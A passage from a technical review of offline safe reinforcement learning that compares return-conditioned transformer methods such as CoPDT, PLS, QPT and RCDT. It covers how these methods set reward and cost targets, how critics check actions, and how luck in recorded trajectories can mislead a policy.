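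A single replacement at the start may not be enough, because the remaining targets can still become infeasible partway through the episode.

### Generating the reward target from the cost limit

CoPDT, the method of Xue and colleagues, chooses a new reward target at every step. The user gives only the cost limit. A second, smaller network, the generator, learns which returns-to-go occurred in the recordings for a given state and cost-to-go. It describes them by a bell curve:

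q(R | C, s) = Normal(μ(C, s), σ(C, s))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the generator outputs for cost-to-go C and state s. Training minimizes −log q(Rₜ | Cₜ, sₜ) over the recorded steps, which makes the recorded returns as probable as possible. In use, the program repeats five steps:

1. Give the generator the current state, the cost-to-go and the recent history.
2. Draw 1,000 possible returns from its bell curve.
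3. Select the value at a high quantile β. At β = 0.99, for example, 99% of the draws lie below the selected value.
4. Give this value to the policy as its return-to-go, together with the cost-to-go, and carry out the action it predicts.
5. Subtract the cost of that action from the cost-to-go.

The generator proposes a target return based on what recorded policies earned from similar states. The program uses this proposal instead of subtracting earned rewards from an initial target, so an early shortfall does not carry over to later steps.

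Xue and colleagues use Bayes' rule to justify the high quantile:

p(R | expert, C, s) ∝ p(R | C, s) × p(expert | R, C, s)

The left side is the probability of a return given that the rest of the episode shows expert behavior. The first factor on the right measures how plausible the return is for this state and cost-to-go, and is small for very high returns. The second factor is the probability that an episode with this return is expert, and it rises with the return. The best target is therefore high but still plausible. CoPDT uses the quantile in place of the second factor, which it does not estimate.

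The quantile falls as the policy uses up its cost allowance:

βₜ = max(β_end, β_start + (β_start − β_end) × (Cₜ − C₁) / C₁)

C₁ is the initial limit, and the usual settings are β_start = 0.99 and β_end = 0.8. The paper prints "min" where this formula has "max". With "min", the quantile would stay at 0.8 until the policy had used its whole allowance, which contradicts the gradual decay the text describes.

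Suppose that half of the recordings from some state went on to earn a reward of 40 and the other half 60, regardless of the cost-to-go. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Cost still allowed, of 10 | Quantile β | Reward target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 58.4 |

The first two targets are higher than the return of any recording. The generator can also produce an infeasible target, because a bell curve has no upper limit. Using a lower quantile makes this less likely.

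The generator also learns from exact cost totals, so it approximates the reward frontier RF rather than the Pareto frontier PF. For a cost-to-go of 10 in the first state, the only example that matches exactly is trajectory C, although trajectory B is better.

Xue and colleagues support the generator with a theorem that bounds how far the policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded behavior. The bound grows with the mismatch between the policy's reward targets and those in the recordings. This mismatch would be small if CoPDT drew targets at random from an accurate generator, but it always picks a value near the top of the distribution, which makes the mismatch, as the theorem measures it, almost as large as possible. The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the mismatch by 19,800, while the total discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100. And because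 the bound is relative to the recorded behavior, it gives little assurance of safety if that behavior itself exceeded the cost limit.

### What the generator changes in practice

When Xue and colleagues train CoPDT on a single task, they train the policy exactly as in the Constrained Decision Transformer, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the reward target. On PointButton1, CoPDT's generator lowered the normalized cost from 5.16 to 0.66. Haroon and Fleming had found that a stricter cost target made almost no difference on this task, so the reward target seems to have been the main cause of the violations. However, the normalized reward also fell from 0.54 to 0.05, so the robot hardly performed its task any more.

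Xue and colleagues also trained one policy for 26 tasks, with limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and removed parts of the method. Removing the generator raised the average cost from 1.45 to 2.08. Separate averages for the 16 navigation tasks, such as Goal and Button, and the ten velocity tasks show a more mixed picture:

| Version | Navigation reward | Navigation cost | Velocity reward | Velocity cost |
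|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 2.20 |
| Without the falling quantile | 0.24 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| Without the generator | 0.39 | 2.55 | 0.77 | 1.32 |

On the navigation tasks, the generator cut the cost by more than half, but it also cut the reward by almost half. On the velocity tasks, it made both worse. On AntVelocityV1, for example, adding the generator lowered the reward from 0.98 to 0.92 and raised the cost from 0.71 to 3.42. The falling quantile helped a little on the navigation tasks and made no difference to cost on the velocity tasks.

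The high quantile matters less than the Bayes argument suggests. A version whose generator outputs a single predicted return, with no quantile to choose, had an average reward of 0.35 and a cost of 1.42, compared with 0.38 and 1.45 for the full method. Lowering β_end from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the average cost only from 1.49 to 1.39, while the reward fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Tuning β_end separately for each task worked better. With single-task policies, the average cost then exceeded the limit on only three of the 26 tasks.

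The deletion experiment described earlier is a harder test because no recorded trajectory met the limit. CoPDT had an average normalized cost of 1.08, compared with 6.65 for the Constrained Decision Transformer, and stayed within the limit on five of the eight tasks. This is possible because a trajectory with a total cost of 40 has a cost-to-go of 10 at some later step, so the generator still has examples of what can follow from a cost allowance of 10. Xue and colleagues interpret the result as stitching. But the average reward fell from 0.51 to 0.23, and was only 0.01 on PointButton1, so some of the safety may come from robots doing very little.

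### Measuring which targets the policy achieves

A trained policy can miss a pair of reward and safety-cost targets even when the pair is feasible in the data. PLS, the method of Wachi and colleagues, therefore chooses targets by running the policy and measuring what it does. It leaves a trained Constrained Decision Transformer unchanged and searches over the two targets that the user would otherwise enter.

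The search uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that interpolate between measurements and attach a margin of error to each estimate. One of them predicts the policy's average reward for every pair of targets, and another predicts its average cost. PLS also assumes that a small change in the targets can change the cost by only a limited amount. Let L be the largest change in cost per unit of distance between two pairs. A new pair z′ then counts as safe if, for some pair z already in the safe set,

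upper estimate of the cost at z + L × distance(z, z′) ≤ cost limit

With a limit of 20, an upper estimate of 14 and L = 0.5, the program may try pairs up to 12 units away. It first tests uncertain pairs that could enlarge the safe set. Once there is little left to learn about safety, it looks for the pair with the highest reward in that set. Wachi and colleagues prove that, if the statistical assumptions hold, then with high probability every pair the program tries has an average cost within the limit. They acknowledge that an accurate model is not always possible and that a few unsafe runs may occur.

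At a limit of 20, PLS was safe on all nine tasks, including the two on which requesting the highest recorded reward had been unsafe. On one of these, Ant-Circle, PLS lowered the normalized cost from 2.23 to 0.77, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. On Ant-Run, better targets raised the reward from 0.72 to 0.78 and lowered the cost from 0.90 to 0.77, which shows that an overambitious request can reduce reward as well as safety.

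PLS needs one pair of reward and cost targets that is already known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues consider such a pair easy to find by setting both targets low. It may be harder to find on Goal and Button tasks, which their experiments do not include. Haroon and Fleming found no safe cost target on those tasks, although they did not also lower the reward target. PLS also finds only the best targets for a given policy, and a different policy might achieve much more.

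*Safe-CDT* adjusts targets for a policy that moves to an environment with different dynamics and a different cost limit. It schedules targets by how achievable they are, which it estimates with the Wilson score, a standard confidence interval for a success rate. The interval is wider when there are fewer episodes, since a few successes are weak evidence. If a policy reaches a target in 9 out of 10 episodes, the 95% interval starts at about 60%, compared with about 83% for 90 out of 100. A scheduler that uses the lower bound will therefore delay an ambitious target until there are enough successes to support it.

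*Safe-CDT* had the lowest observed violation rate of the methods compared on its two main environments. It also reweights by cost and retrains part of the network, so this result does not show how much the scheduling contributed.

### Letting a person choose from what the policy has learned

So far one target has been a limit, which determines which target to relax. Many problems instead have several rewards, none of which has priority. For these, Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), by Reymond and colleagues, leaves the choice to the user. It trains a single network to reproduce many different combinations of returns. The user then picks from the combinations that no other combination beats on every reward. The request is feasible because the method has already obtained that result.

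Unlike the other methods in this section, PCN collects its own data during training, and it does so by requesting slightly higher returns than it has achieved. It picks one of the best combinations of returns so far and raises the return for one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective's returns among the best combinations. The network then attempts the new request, and PCN stores the resulting trajectory under the returns it actually earned.

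In the invented dataset, the best combinations are A, B, D and E, and the standard deviations are about 22 for reward and 12 for cost. Starting from D, PCN could keep the reward target at 85 and lower the cost target to as little as 8. No recording reaches a reward of 85 at cost 10, but an attempt may show that it is possible, and a failed attempt can still be a useful example. PCN could also start from B and set a cost target below zero, which is impossible to meet. The cap on the increase therefore only makes requests more likely to be achievable, although Reymond and colleagues argue that it keeps them achievable. An attempt can also incur more cost than its target, so this way of testing a request is best suited to simulators.

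*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applied PCN to a model of the first wave of the epidemic in Belgium. Each week from the end of the lockdown in May 2020 until the end of August, the policy set the share of work, school and leisure contacts to allow. The two objectives were to reduce hospitalizations and missed contacts. For some levels of missed contacts, PCN found policies with over 20,000 fewer hospitalizations than policies that kept restrictions constant.

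The policies came close to the requested combinations. With each objective normalized, the average shortfall was 0.007 in the deterministic model and 0.024 in the version with chance events. The paper gives these shortfalls as 3,633 and 1,059 hospitalizations, but it appears to have swapped the two numbers, since their ratio matches that of the normalized shortfalls only in reverse order.

Some policies met the requested totals but did not behave as a decision maker would want. They lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out, and infections were growing quickly by the end of the simulation. Hospitalizations had only just begun to rise again, so their total stayed low. Other policies on the list achieved similar totals without a new wave. Anyone choosing from such a list therefore needs to see each policy's course over time as well as its two totals.

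### Predicting returns from preferences

A long list of combinations is awkward for users who know only how much they care about each objective. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, let the user enter weights instead, such as 80% for speed and 20% for saving energy. Their method, PEDA, learns from the recordings which returns go with which weights and requests those returns. Zhu and colleagues object to requesting the maximum of every objective along with the weights, because the network has never seen such a combination and competing objectives cannot all reach their maximum together.

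The dataset built for this work contains 1.8 million trajectories, each labelled with the weights its policy gave to the objectives. Methods are compared by hypervolume, which measures the range of return combinations that at least one learned result equals or beats. On a simulated running robot that trades speed against energy, the better of the two networks reached 5.78 million, against 5.79 million for the expert policies in the data. On MO-Ant, a four-legged robot, it reached 6.07 million when trained on recordings of partly random behavior, more than the 5.61 million of the policies that produced them. The network also followed requested returns closely within the recorded range and to some extent beyond it. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the predicted returns contributed.

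Weights are a poor substitute for a cost limit. Suppose the user of the invented dataset subtracts λ units of reward for every unit of cost. The best trajectory is then E if λ is below 1, D between 1 and about 1.7, B between about 1.7 and 4, and A above 4. A user who wants a cost of at most 10 would have to know that a weight of 2 achieves this but 1.5 does not. No weight selects some combinations of reward and cost. If D earned 70 instead of 85, it would still be the best choice within a cost limit of 20, but B or E would score higher than D for every λ. Reymond and colleagues designed PCN partly to avoid missing such combinations. In a test problem that has many of them, in which a submarine collects treasure, PCN found all ten of the best trade-offs.

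PEDA also depends on the behavior in its data. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that PEDA relies heavily on good demonstrations, and instead uses estimates of action values to improve the policy. The paper reports that this makes its method more robust than PEDA to poor demonstrations and keeps it competitive on expert data, although its solutions are slightly less densely spaced.

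### What the user gives up

A user who asks for a reward of 90 may not want a policy that targets 60. If the reward measures how far a robot carries a parcel, two thirds of the distance may be worthless, and the user might prefer to cancel the run or allow a higher cost. The simple projection makes that choice possible because the program can calculate before the first step that the reward target is 30 too high. It only has to report this and wait for the user to decide. If it replaces the target silently, the conflict is as hidden from the user as when a policy ignores one of the targets. CoPDT has no point at which to ask the user, because the user never enters a reward target and the generator keeps revising its own.

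The replacement can also be wrong if the estimate of what is feasible is wrong. If B was a lucky run, a request for reward 60 at cost 5 looks feasible but may lead to a violation. PLS would probably detect this after enough runs, whereas a program that uses only the recordings would make the same replacement every time.

Caution also reduces reward, even when a policy could safely earn more. With its standard settings, CoPDT earned a reward of 0.36 on PointGoal1 and used 56% of the cost limit. With a quantile tuned for that task, it earned 0.51 and used 87%. In the stitching example, projection loses even more reward, because it lowers the target to 60 although a policy could earn 90 within the limit.

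## Checking actions against learned estimates of reward and cost

Projection limits targets to totals that the policy or its data have already produced. Finding a better route, such as the switch from E to A in the stitching example, requires critics, which are learned estimates of the reward and cost that follow from an action.

Critics also address a weakness of imitation, which is that a low recorded cost may be due to luck. Suppose a careful action incurs a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten, a reckless action incurs it in nine out of ten, and the recorded policies took the careful action in only 10% of episodes. Careful episodes with no cost then make up 9% of the recordings (10% × 90%), and so do reckless episodes with no cost (90% × 10%). When asked for zero cost, a policy that imitates the recordings perfectly therefore takes each action half the time. Its average cost is 5, while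 always taking the careful action would average 1.

In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this problem with rewards instead of costs. In their game, one lever gives a reward more often than the other, but the recorded policy pulled it less often, so both levers produced the same number of rewards. Decision Transformer failed to settle on the better lever, while a version trained with a critic came close to the best possible result. The critic helps because it averages over all recordings of an action, including those where the action earned no reward.

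Training adjusts a cost critic until its estimate for an action equals the cost of that step plus its estimate for the policy's next action. Its estimates can therefore combine parts of different trajectories. E reaches the shared state with a reward of 60 and a cost of 5. If the policy continues from there like A, exact critics assign E's first action a reward of 90 and a cost of 5, totals that no trajectory has. But if the policy continues like E half the time, the expected cost is 17.5, which is above the limit of 10. The expected cost is within the limit only if the policy follows A from the shared state at least 80% of the time, so the critics must be used to improve the policy as well as to check it.

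### Critics in training and at every step

The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues uses critics for both purposes. Its training loss adds two terms to imitation:

loss = imitation error − α_r × Q_r + α_c × Q_c

Q_r and Q_c are the average reward and cost that the critics predict for the policy's own actions. Each weight α is a constant that the engineer chooses, divided by the average size of the corresponding critic's estimates, so rescaling the costs does not change the strength of the cost penalty. The loss does not contain the cost limit, so it penalizes predicted cost even when the policy is well within the limit.

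The limit enters when the policy runs. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Add random noise to a default reward target to get a set of candidates, normally 50. Give all of them the same cost-to-go.
2. Run the transformer on all the candidates in parallel, which produces one action for each.
3. Drop every action whose predicted cost exceeds the cost-to-go.
4. Carry out the remaining action with the highest predicted reward.
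5. Subtract the resulting reward and cost from every candidate's targets.

This treats cost as a limit and reward as something to maximize. A request for a reward of 40 at a cost of 10 can lead to B, which has a reward of 60, whereas B2R would imitate A.

The check can only choose among the actions the transformer proposes. In the earlier smoothing calculation with both widths at 10, the safe action is more likely only when the reward target is below about 76. If the noise spreads the candidates' reward targets between 85 and 95, a policy that always takes the more likely action will propose the risky one 50 times.

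### When no candidate passes

In their appendix, Hu and colleagues mention a hard safety constraint and an adjustable trade-off between reward and safety as possible criteria for choosing an action, but they do not give a rule for when the hard constraint rules out every candidate. This is bound to happen once an episode exceeds its cost limit, because the cost-to-go is then negative and an accurate critic never predicts a negative cost.

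If no action passes the cost check, an engineer could make the program take the action with the lowest predicted cost, or stop the machine and alert the user. This would be a useful warning that a return-conditioned policy without critics doesn't give, but it would reveal only a conflict with the cost limit. If a safe action passes and earns 60 instead of the requested 90, the program continues without a warning.

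With ideal critics, the list of passing actions need not become empty once an action has passed at the start. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the cost critic is exact, and the candidates always include the action the critic expects the policy to take. If an action with a predicted cost of 8 passes and incurs a cost of 1, the policy's expected next action has a predicted cost of 7, and the allowance has also fallen by 1. That action therefore passes too, and the same holds at each later step until the episode ends.

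QPT does not quite meet these conditions. Its critics receive only the state and the action, while the policy's next action also depends on the targets, which the program varies. The critics also discount later costs, but the countdown subtracts them in full. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost of 0.1 per step over 1,000 steps adds up to 100, but the critic's estimate at the start would be only about 10, so the action would pass the check at a limit of 10. QPT's settings table does not list the discount factor, so the size of this error is unclear.

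### What each critic contributes

Hu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the driving task harddense and on HopperVelocity. All the versions below also use relabelled copies:

| Version | harddense reward | harddense cost | HopperVelocity reward | HopperVelocity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critics | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Reward critic in training | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
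| Cost critic in training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Both critics in training | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Selection step only | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Both critics in training, and selection | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Training with the reward critic alone raised the reward on HopperVelocity but brought the cost almost to the limit. Training with the cost critic alone made the robot very safe but nearly useless, as expected from a penalty that applies even below the limit. Training with both critics made the policy safe on both tasks, even before the selection step was applied.

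Selection then raised the reward on HopperVelocity from 0.69 to 0.88 and lowered the cost slightly. It had little effect on a policy trained without critics, perhaps because that policy produced few good alternatives. On harddense, it made little difference in either case. As the number of candidates on that task rose from 1 to 100, the reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 and the cost between 0.80 and 0.90. Hu and colleagues describe a rise in performance followed by a decline, but most of these differences are within the variation between training runs.

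The balance between the two critics still needs tuning. On HopperVelocity, strengthening the reward term raised the reward up to a point, but beyond that the reward fell sharply. Strengthening the cost term lowered both cost and reward.

### Goal and Button tasks

In both ablation tasks, relabelling alone already kept the cost within the limit. The Button tasks are a harder test because the Constrained Decision Transformer far exceeds its limits on them. Hu and colleagues varied the cost limit on CarButton1 and PointButton1, adjusting the reward target each time. QPT stayed within the limits, while the Constrained Decision Transformer earned more reward but exceeded them. Because both targets changed, the test does not show how QPT responds to a stricter limit when the reward target stays the same.

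Their main results, at a limit of 10, show how much reward the added safety cost. Each cell gives reward and then normalized cost:

| Task | Constrained Decision Transformer | Imitation of safe trajectories | QPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.62, 7.17 | 0.10, 0.63 | 0.13, 0.81 |
| CarButton1 | 0.16, 4.91 | 0.05, 0.51 | −0.15, 0.87 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.70, 1.54 | 0.42, 0.70 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.72, 2.25 | 0.39, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.44 |

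A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest-reward recorded trajectory, so QPT's negative reward on CarButton1 means it earned less than any recording. Imitating the safe trajectories gave more reward at a lower cost on that task. But on the two Goal tasks, QPT earned most of the Constrained Decision Transformer's reward at less than half the cost. It also earned much more reward than imitating the safe trajectories did, which is good evidence that critics can do more than make a policy cautious.

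### Critics that act only during training

Bai and colleagues use critics in training but do not check actions afterwards. Their method, RCDT, adds a reward bonus and a cost penalty to the imitation loss, and gives each trajectory the weight described earlier, which rises with reward and falls as cost passes a reference value. The strength λ of the cost penalty adapts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + b × (estimated cost − κ))

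Here b is a small step size, 0.0003 in the experiments, and κ is a reference cost of 10. If the estimated cost stays at 15, a thousand updates raise λ by 1.5. If the estimate falls below 10, λ shrinks, so the penalty can weaken when the policy is safe enough, unlike the fixed cost term in QPT.

Bai and colleagues call κ a reference level rather than a hard constraint. The cost estimate averages the remaining cost at steps throughout an episode. If cost accrues evenly, this average is about half the total, so a reference level of 10 corresponds to an episode cost of about 20. The user sets the actual limit later through the cost-to-go. From then on, RCDT works like a Constrained Decision Transformer and does not check whether an action fits the remaining allowance.

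On 34 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, RCDT exceeded the cost limit on five, compared with 11 for the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). The gain was largest on the driving tasks, where average reward rose from 0.40 to 0.69 and average cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71. On the Safety Gym tasks, which include Goal, Push and Circle, average cost fell only from 1.09 to 0.95. RCDT's costs remained high on PointGoal2 (1.78), CarGoal2 (1.62) and CarCircle2 (2.46), and on CarCircle1 its cost was higher than CDT's (2.14 against 1.78). The comparison leaves out the four Button tasks.

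Each figure is an average over three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gym and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Bai and colleagues do not give results for the strictest limit alone. In Safety Gym, a policy that always incurs a cost of 30 would have normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for an average of 0.875. It would count as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. The averaging matters for RCDT because on five of the six tasks where it brought the average below 1, the average was between 0.95 and 0.99.

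The ablations also leave the role of the cost critic uncertain. They cover three velocity tasks, two of which are shown here:

| Version | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | Hopper reward | Hopper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Weights and reward critic | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Weights and cost penalty | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
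| Reward critic and cost penalty | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| All three (RCDT) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The original policy was already safe, and every version of the new method incurred more cost than it did on both Swimmer and Hopper. Adding the cost penalty to the method's other two parts removed some of this extra cost. Adding the trajectory weights also reduced cost, by slightly less than the penalty did on Swimmer and by much more on Hopper. The experiment does not show that a cost critic can make an unsafe policy safe.

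Tests with poorer data are more informative. Bai and colleagues removed the trajectories with the highest rewards from five velocity datasets, or kept only the best and the worst. In 30 such settings, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the cost limit twice and RCDT never did. With the best 40% of HalfCheetah trajectories removed, both policies had a reward of 0.86, but the Constrained Decision Transformer had a cost of 1.64, compared with 0.75 for RCDT.

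### Comparing predicted and requested return

Methods with a single target can use a critic more simply, by comparing its predicted return with the target. Wang and colleagues' Critic-Guided Decision Transformer does this during training. The critic predicts a normal distribution of returns for each action, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy's loss is the imitation error plus a penalty on the squared gap ((R − μ) / σ)², where R is the return-to-go. The penalty can weigh a predicted shortfall more heavily than an excess, and its weight in the loss grows gradually during training. The imitation term limits the damage if the critic overrates unfamiliar actions.

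The resulting policy followed requested returns more closely than Decision Transformer did. On nine datasets of simulated robots, its total score was 741.5, compared with 699.2.

Doctor, a method by Pei and colleagues, checks actions against predicted returns when the policy runs. It samples several return targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and carries out the action whose predicted return is closest to the request. If the request is higher than every prediction, Doctor chooses the action with the highest predicted return.

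They also bound the error of a single decision. If the best candidate's true value is ρ away from the request and every prediction is within ε of the truth, the chosen action's true value is at most ρ + 2ε away from the request. More candidates can reduce ρ but not ε. In their ablation, removing the check raised the average gap between requested and achieved return from 12.0 to 28.6 on one walking robot and from 10.4 to 12.9 on another.

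Doctor also reduced adverse events in a simulation of medical treatment. With a target of 40% of the best recorded return, it had 52% fewer adverse events than plain imitation. With a target of 80%, the clinical return was higher, but it had only 40% fewer. The user could therefore choose a more cautious treatment policy by lowering the target, but could not set a limit on adverse events, because these events counted only as a penalty in the reward. Pei and colleagues leave constrained targets to future work.

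If there is a cost limit, choosing the action closest to both the reward and cost targets could break it, just as projecting to the nearest recorded pair can. QPT's separate test avoids this problem, but unlike Doctor, it doesn't guarantee that at least one action will be left to choose.

Errors in the two critics also have different effects. If reward estimates are off by at most ε, the chosen action's true reward is within 2ε of the highest true reward among the actions that passed. The same error in cost estimates can let through an action whose true cost exceeds the allowance by up to ε.

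### A small bias in the cost critic

In 2023, Liu and colleagues' main objection to cost estimates was that their absolute values must be accurate, whereas reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly. Suppose the remaining allowance is 10, one action leads to a reward of 60 at cost 5, and another leads to 70 at cost 12. If the cost critic's estimates are all 2 too low, both actions pass and the program takes the unsafe one because its reward is higher. If they are all 6 too high, neither passes. The same errors in both reward estimates would not change their ranking.

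Errors in the learned cost estimate can distort RCDT's penalty weight, λ. If the cost limit is 10 and the estimate is 5 too low, λ keeps shrinking until the true cost reaches 15. In QPT, an error of this kind affects the selection step but has little effect on the training loss, because adding a constant to every cost estimate does not change which action has the lowest cost.

Errors in a critic's cost estimates can bias the choice of actions even when they average zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that minimizing a noisy cost estimate favors actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, so rewarding but unsafe actions are mistaken for safe ones. Training can then spread the error, because the critic's estimates for later steps are used as targets for its estimates at earlier steps. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual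 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared a critic's estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes and found severe underestimation in a standard method that also violated its cost limits.

A selection step can have the same problem. Suppose every candidate has a true cost of 12, the allowance is 10, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2. Each candidate then has a 16% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, at least one of 50 candidates passes almost every time. Real errors for similar actions are probably correlated, which would weaken the effect. The cost on harddense also did not rise with the number of candidates.

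The usual safeguard is to make the cost estimate cautious. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains several critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does the same with recorded data. If five critics predict costs of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 for an action, their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 2. The mean plus two standard deviations is 11, so the action fails the check if the cost allowance is 10. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains the critic to predict a cost above a threshold for unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

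QPT trains two critics for reward and two for cost, and uses the lower estimate from each pair as the training target. This guards against overestimating reward, but it also makes QPT more likely to underestimate cost. If two cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the lower one is on average about 1.1 below the true cost.

Even so, QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks in Hu and colleagues' main comparison. The ablations suggest a reason, because on both tasks the policy was already safe before the selection step, so its safety did not depend on comparing an estimate with the limit. The imitation term also keeps actions close to the recordings, where critics should be more accurate. But neither Hu and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues report how far their cost estimates were from the policies' actual costs, so it is unclear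 whether the bias was small or the training penalty made up for it.

Using the higher of QPT's two cost estimates would be a simple test. It would probably reduce reward, since *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges that a cautious estimate leaves fewer policies to choose from. The stricter check would also leave the candidate list empty more often, and QPT has no fallback rule for that case.

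## Whether recorded trajectories show what is feasible

Relabelling, B2R and simple projection all use the recorded trajectories to determine what a user can reasonably request. In the invented dataset, PF(10) is 60, so no trajectory earned more than 60 at a cost of at most 10. As an estimate of what is feasible, 60 may be too low, because a policy may be able to earn more by joining parts of different trajectories. It may also be too high, because the trajectory that earned 60 may have been lucky.

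### Combinations missing from the data

In the stitching example, trajectories A and E share a state halfway through the episode, so in a deterministic environment a policy can combine either first half with either second half:

| First half | Second half | Total reward | Total cost | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 at cost 0) | A (30 at cost 0) | 40 | 0 | yes |
| A (10 at cost 0) | E (35 at cost 25) | 45 | 25 | no |
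| E (60 at cost 5) | A (30 at cost 0) | 90 | 5 | no |
| E (60 at cost 5) | E (35 at cost 25) | 95 | 30 | yes |

If ten trajectories passed through that state, there would be 100 combinations, and the data would show only ten of them.

Relabelling, B2R and projection all miss the combination that earns 90 at a cost of 5. CoPDT, which generates a new reward target at every step, could complete the combination from the shared state, where A's second half shows that another 30 is available at no cost. But at the start of the episode it can learn only from the returns of whole trajectories, and nothing in those returns would lead it to begin like E.

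Wang and Zhou (2025) observe in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* that the Constrained Decision Transformer often cannot produce policies better than those in its data. They add Q-learning, which trains critics. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *GAS* that this requires training many policies for each cost limit and is extremely inefficient.

GAS, their own method, is designed to stitch trajectories together without critics. For each state and remaining cost allowance, it estimates the highest return that any recorded trajectory achieved from that state onward within the allowance. In effect, this gives each state its own Pareto frontier. GAS also cuts trajectories into shorter segments, so E's first half shows what a policy can do from E's starting state with half an episode left. This is useful when a robot returns to similar states, as it does when running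 in a circle.

However, a segment counts only if it is as long as the rest of the episode. At the first step, only whole trajectories are long enough, so GAS would still estimate 60 in the example above. Critics do not have this restriction, so they can estimate 90.

Liu, Li and colleagues report that, across 12 scenarios, GAS was safer than eight other methods under tight limits and performed 6% better under loose ones. GAS also rebalances the data and uses a different network, so stitching may account for only part of the gain.

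Critics can misjudge the combined route because nobody has recorded it. If the state does not include speed, and E reaches the shared position quickly while A reaches it slowly, A's second half may be impossible after E's first half. Critics also need enough data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned policies could beat critic-based methods with only 25 human demonstrations of a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. With 5,000 expert trajectories, the critic-based methods recovered.

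### Trajectories that were lucky

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the opposite error with a small gambling game. One action always earns 1. A second earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5, and a third is also a losing gamble. The recorded policy chose each action a third of the time. Of the recordings that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure action and one third took the second. A policy asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is

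2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More recordings do not help, because the policy already imitates the successful ones perfectly. The recordings in which the same gamble failed have a different return, so they do not affect how the policy responds to this request.

The same can happen with a pair of targets. Suppose a delivery robot can take a quiet street or a busy one. The quiet street always brings a reward of 60 at a safety cost of 5. The busy street always brings a reward of 90, but its cost is 5 when it is clear and 45 when it is crowded, and each happens half the time. The robot cannot tell whether the busy street is clear before it chooses, and the recorded policies chose each street equally often.

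The robot cannot average a reward of 90 at an average cost of 10, even though a quarter of the recordings earned 90 at a cost of 5. The busy street costs 25 on average. To keep the average cost within 10, the robot can take it at most a quarter of the time, and taking it that often gives an average reward of 67.5.

Relabelling, B2R and projection all have this problem. The best trajectory within the limit is a lucky trip down the busy street, so relabelling copies it and projection leaves the request unchanged. B2R deletes the trips that cost 45 and keeps the lucky ones, which makes the busy street look safe. Even a policy that ignored the reward target and imitated the remaining trajectories would take the busy street a third of the time, for an average cost of 11.7. Training only on safe trajectories therefore does not guarantee a safe policy when which trajectories are safe depends on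 chance.

Larger datasets can make the problem worse. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of breaking a rule on each of 1,000 steps, for an average cost of 20 per episode. About 1% of its episodes have a cost of 10 or less. A dataset of 100 episodes has about a 64% chance of including at least one of these, and a dataset of 1,000 is almost certain to. The frontier uses the best recorded trajectory within the cost limit, so it is more likely to reflect luck as the dataset grows.

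### Conditioning on averages

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a trajectory reached it does not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The delivery robot's request does not meet this condition, because knowing that a trip down the busy street had a total cost of 5 raises the probability of a clear street from one half to one.

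Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar trajectories. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the trajectories into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help predict the environment's response, so that they reflect behavior instead of luck.
2. Calculate the average return of each cluster.
3. Train a return-conditioned policy with these averages as its labels.

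ESPER was tested on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent that occasionally neglects one column, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's highest average return across targets, and the maximum possible is 1. CQL is a critic-based method.

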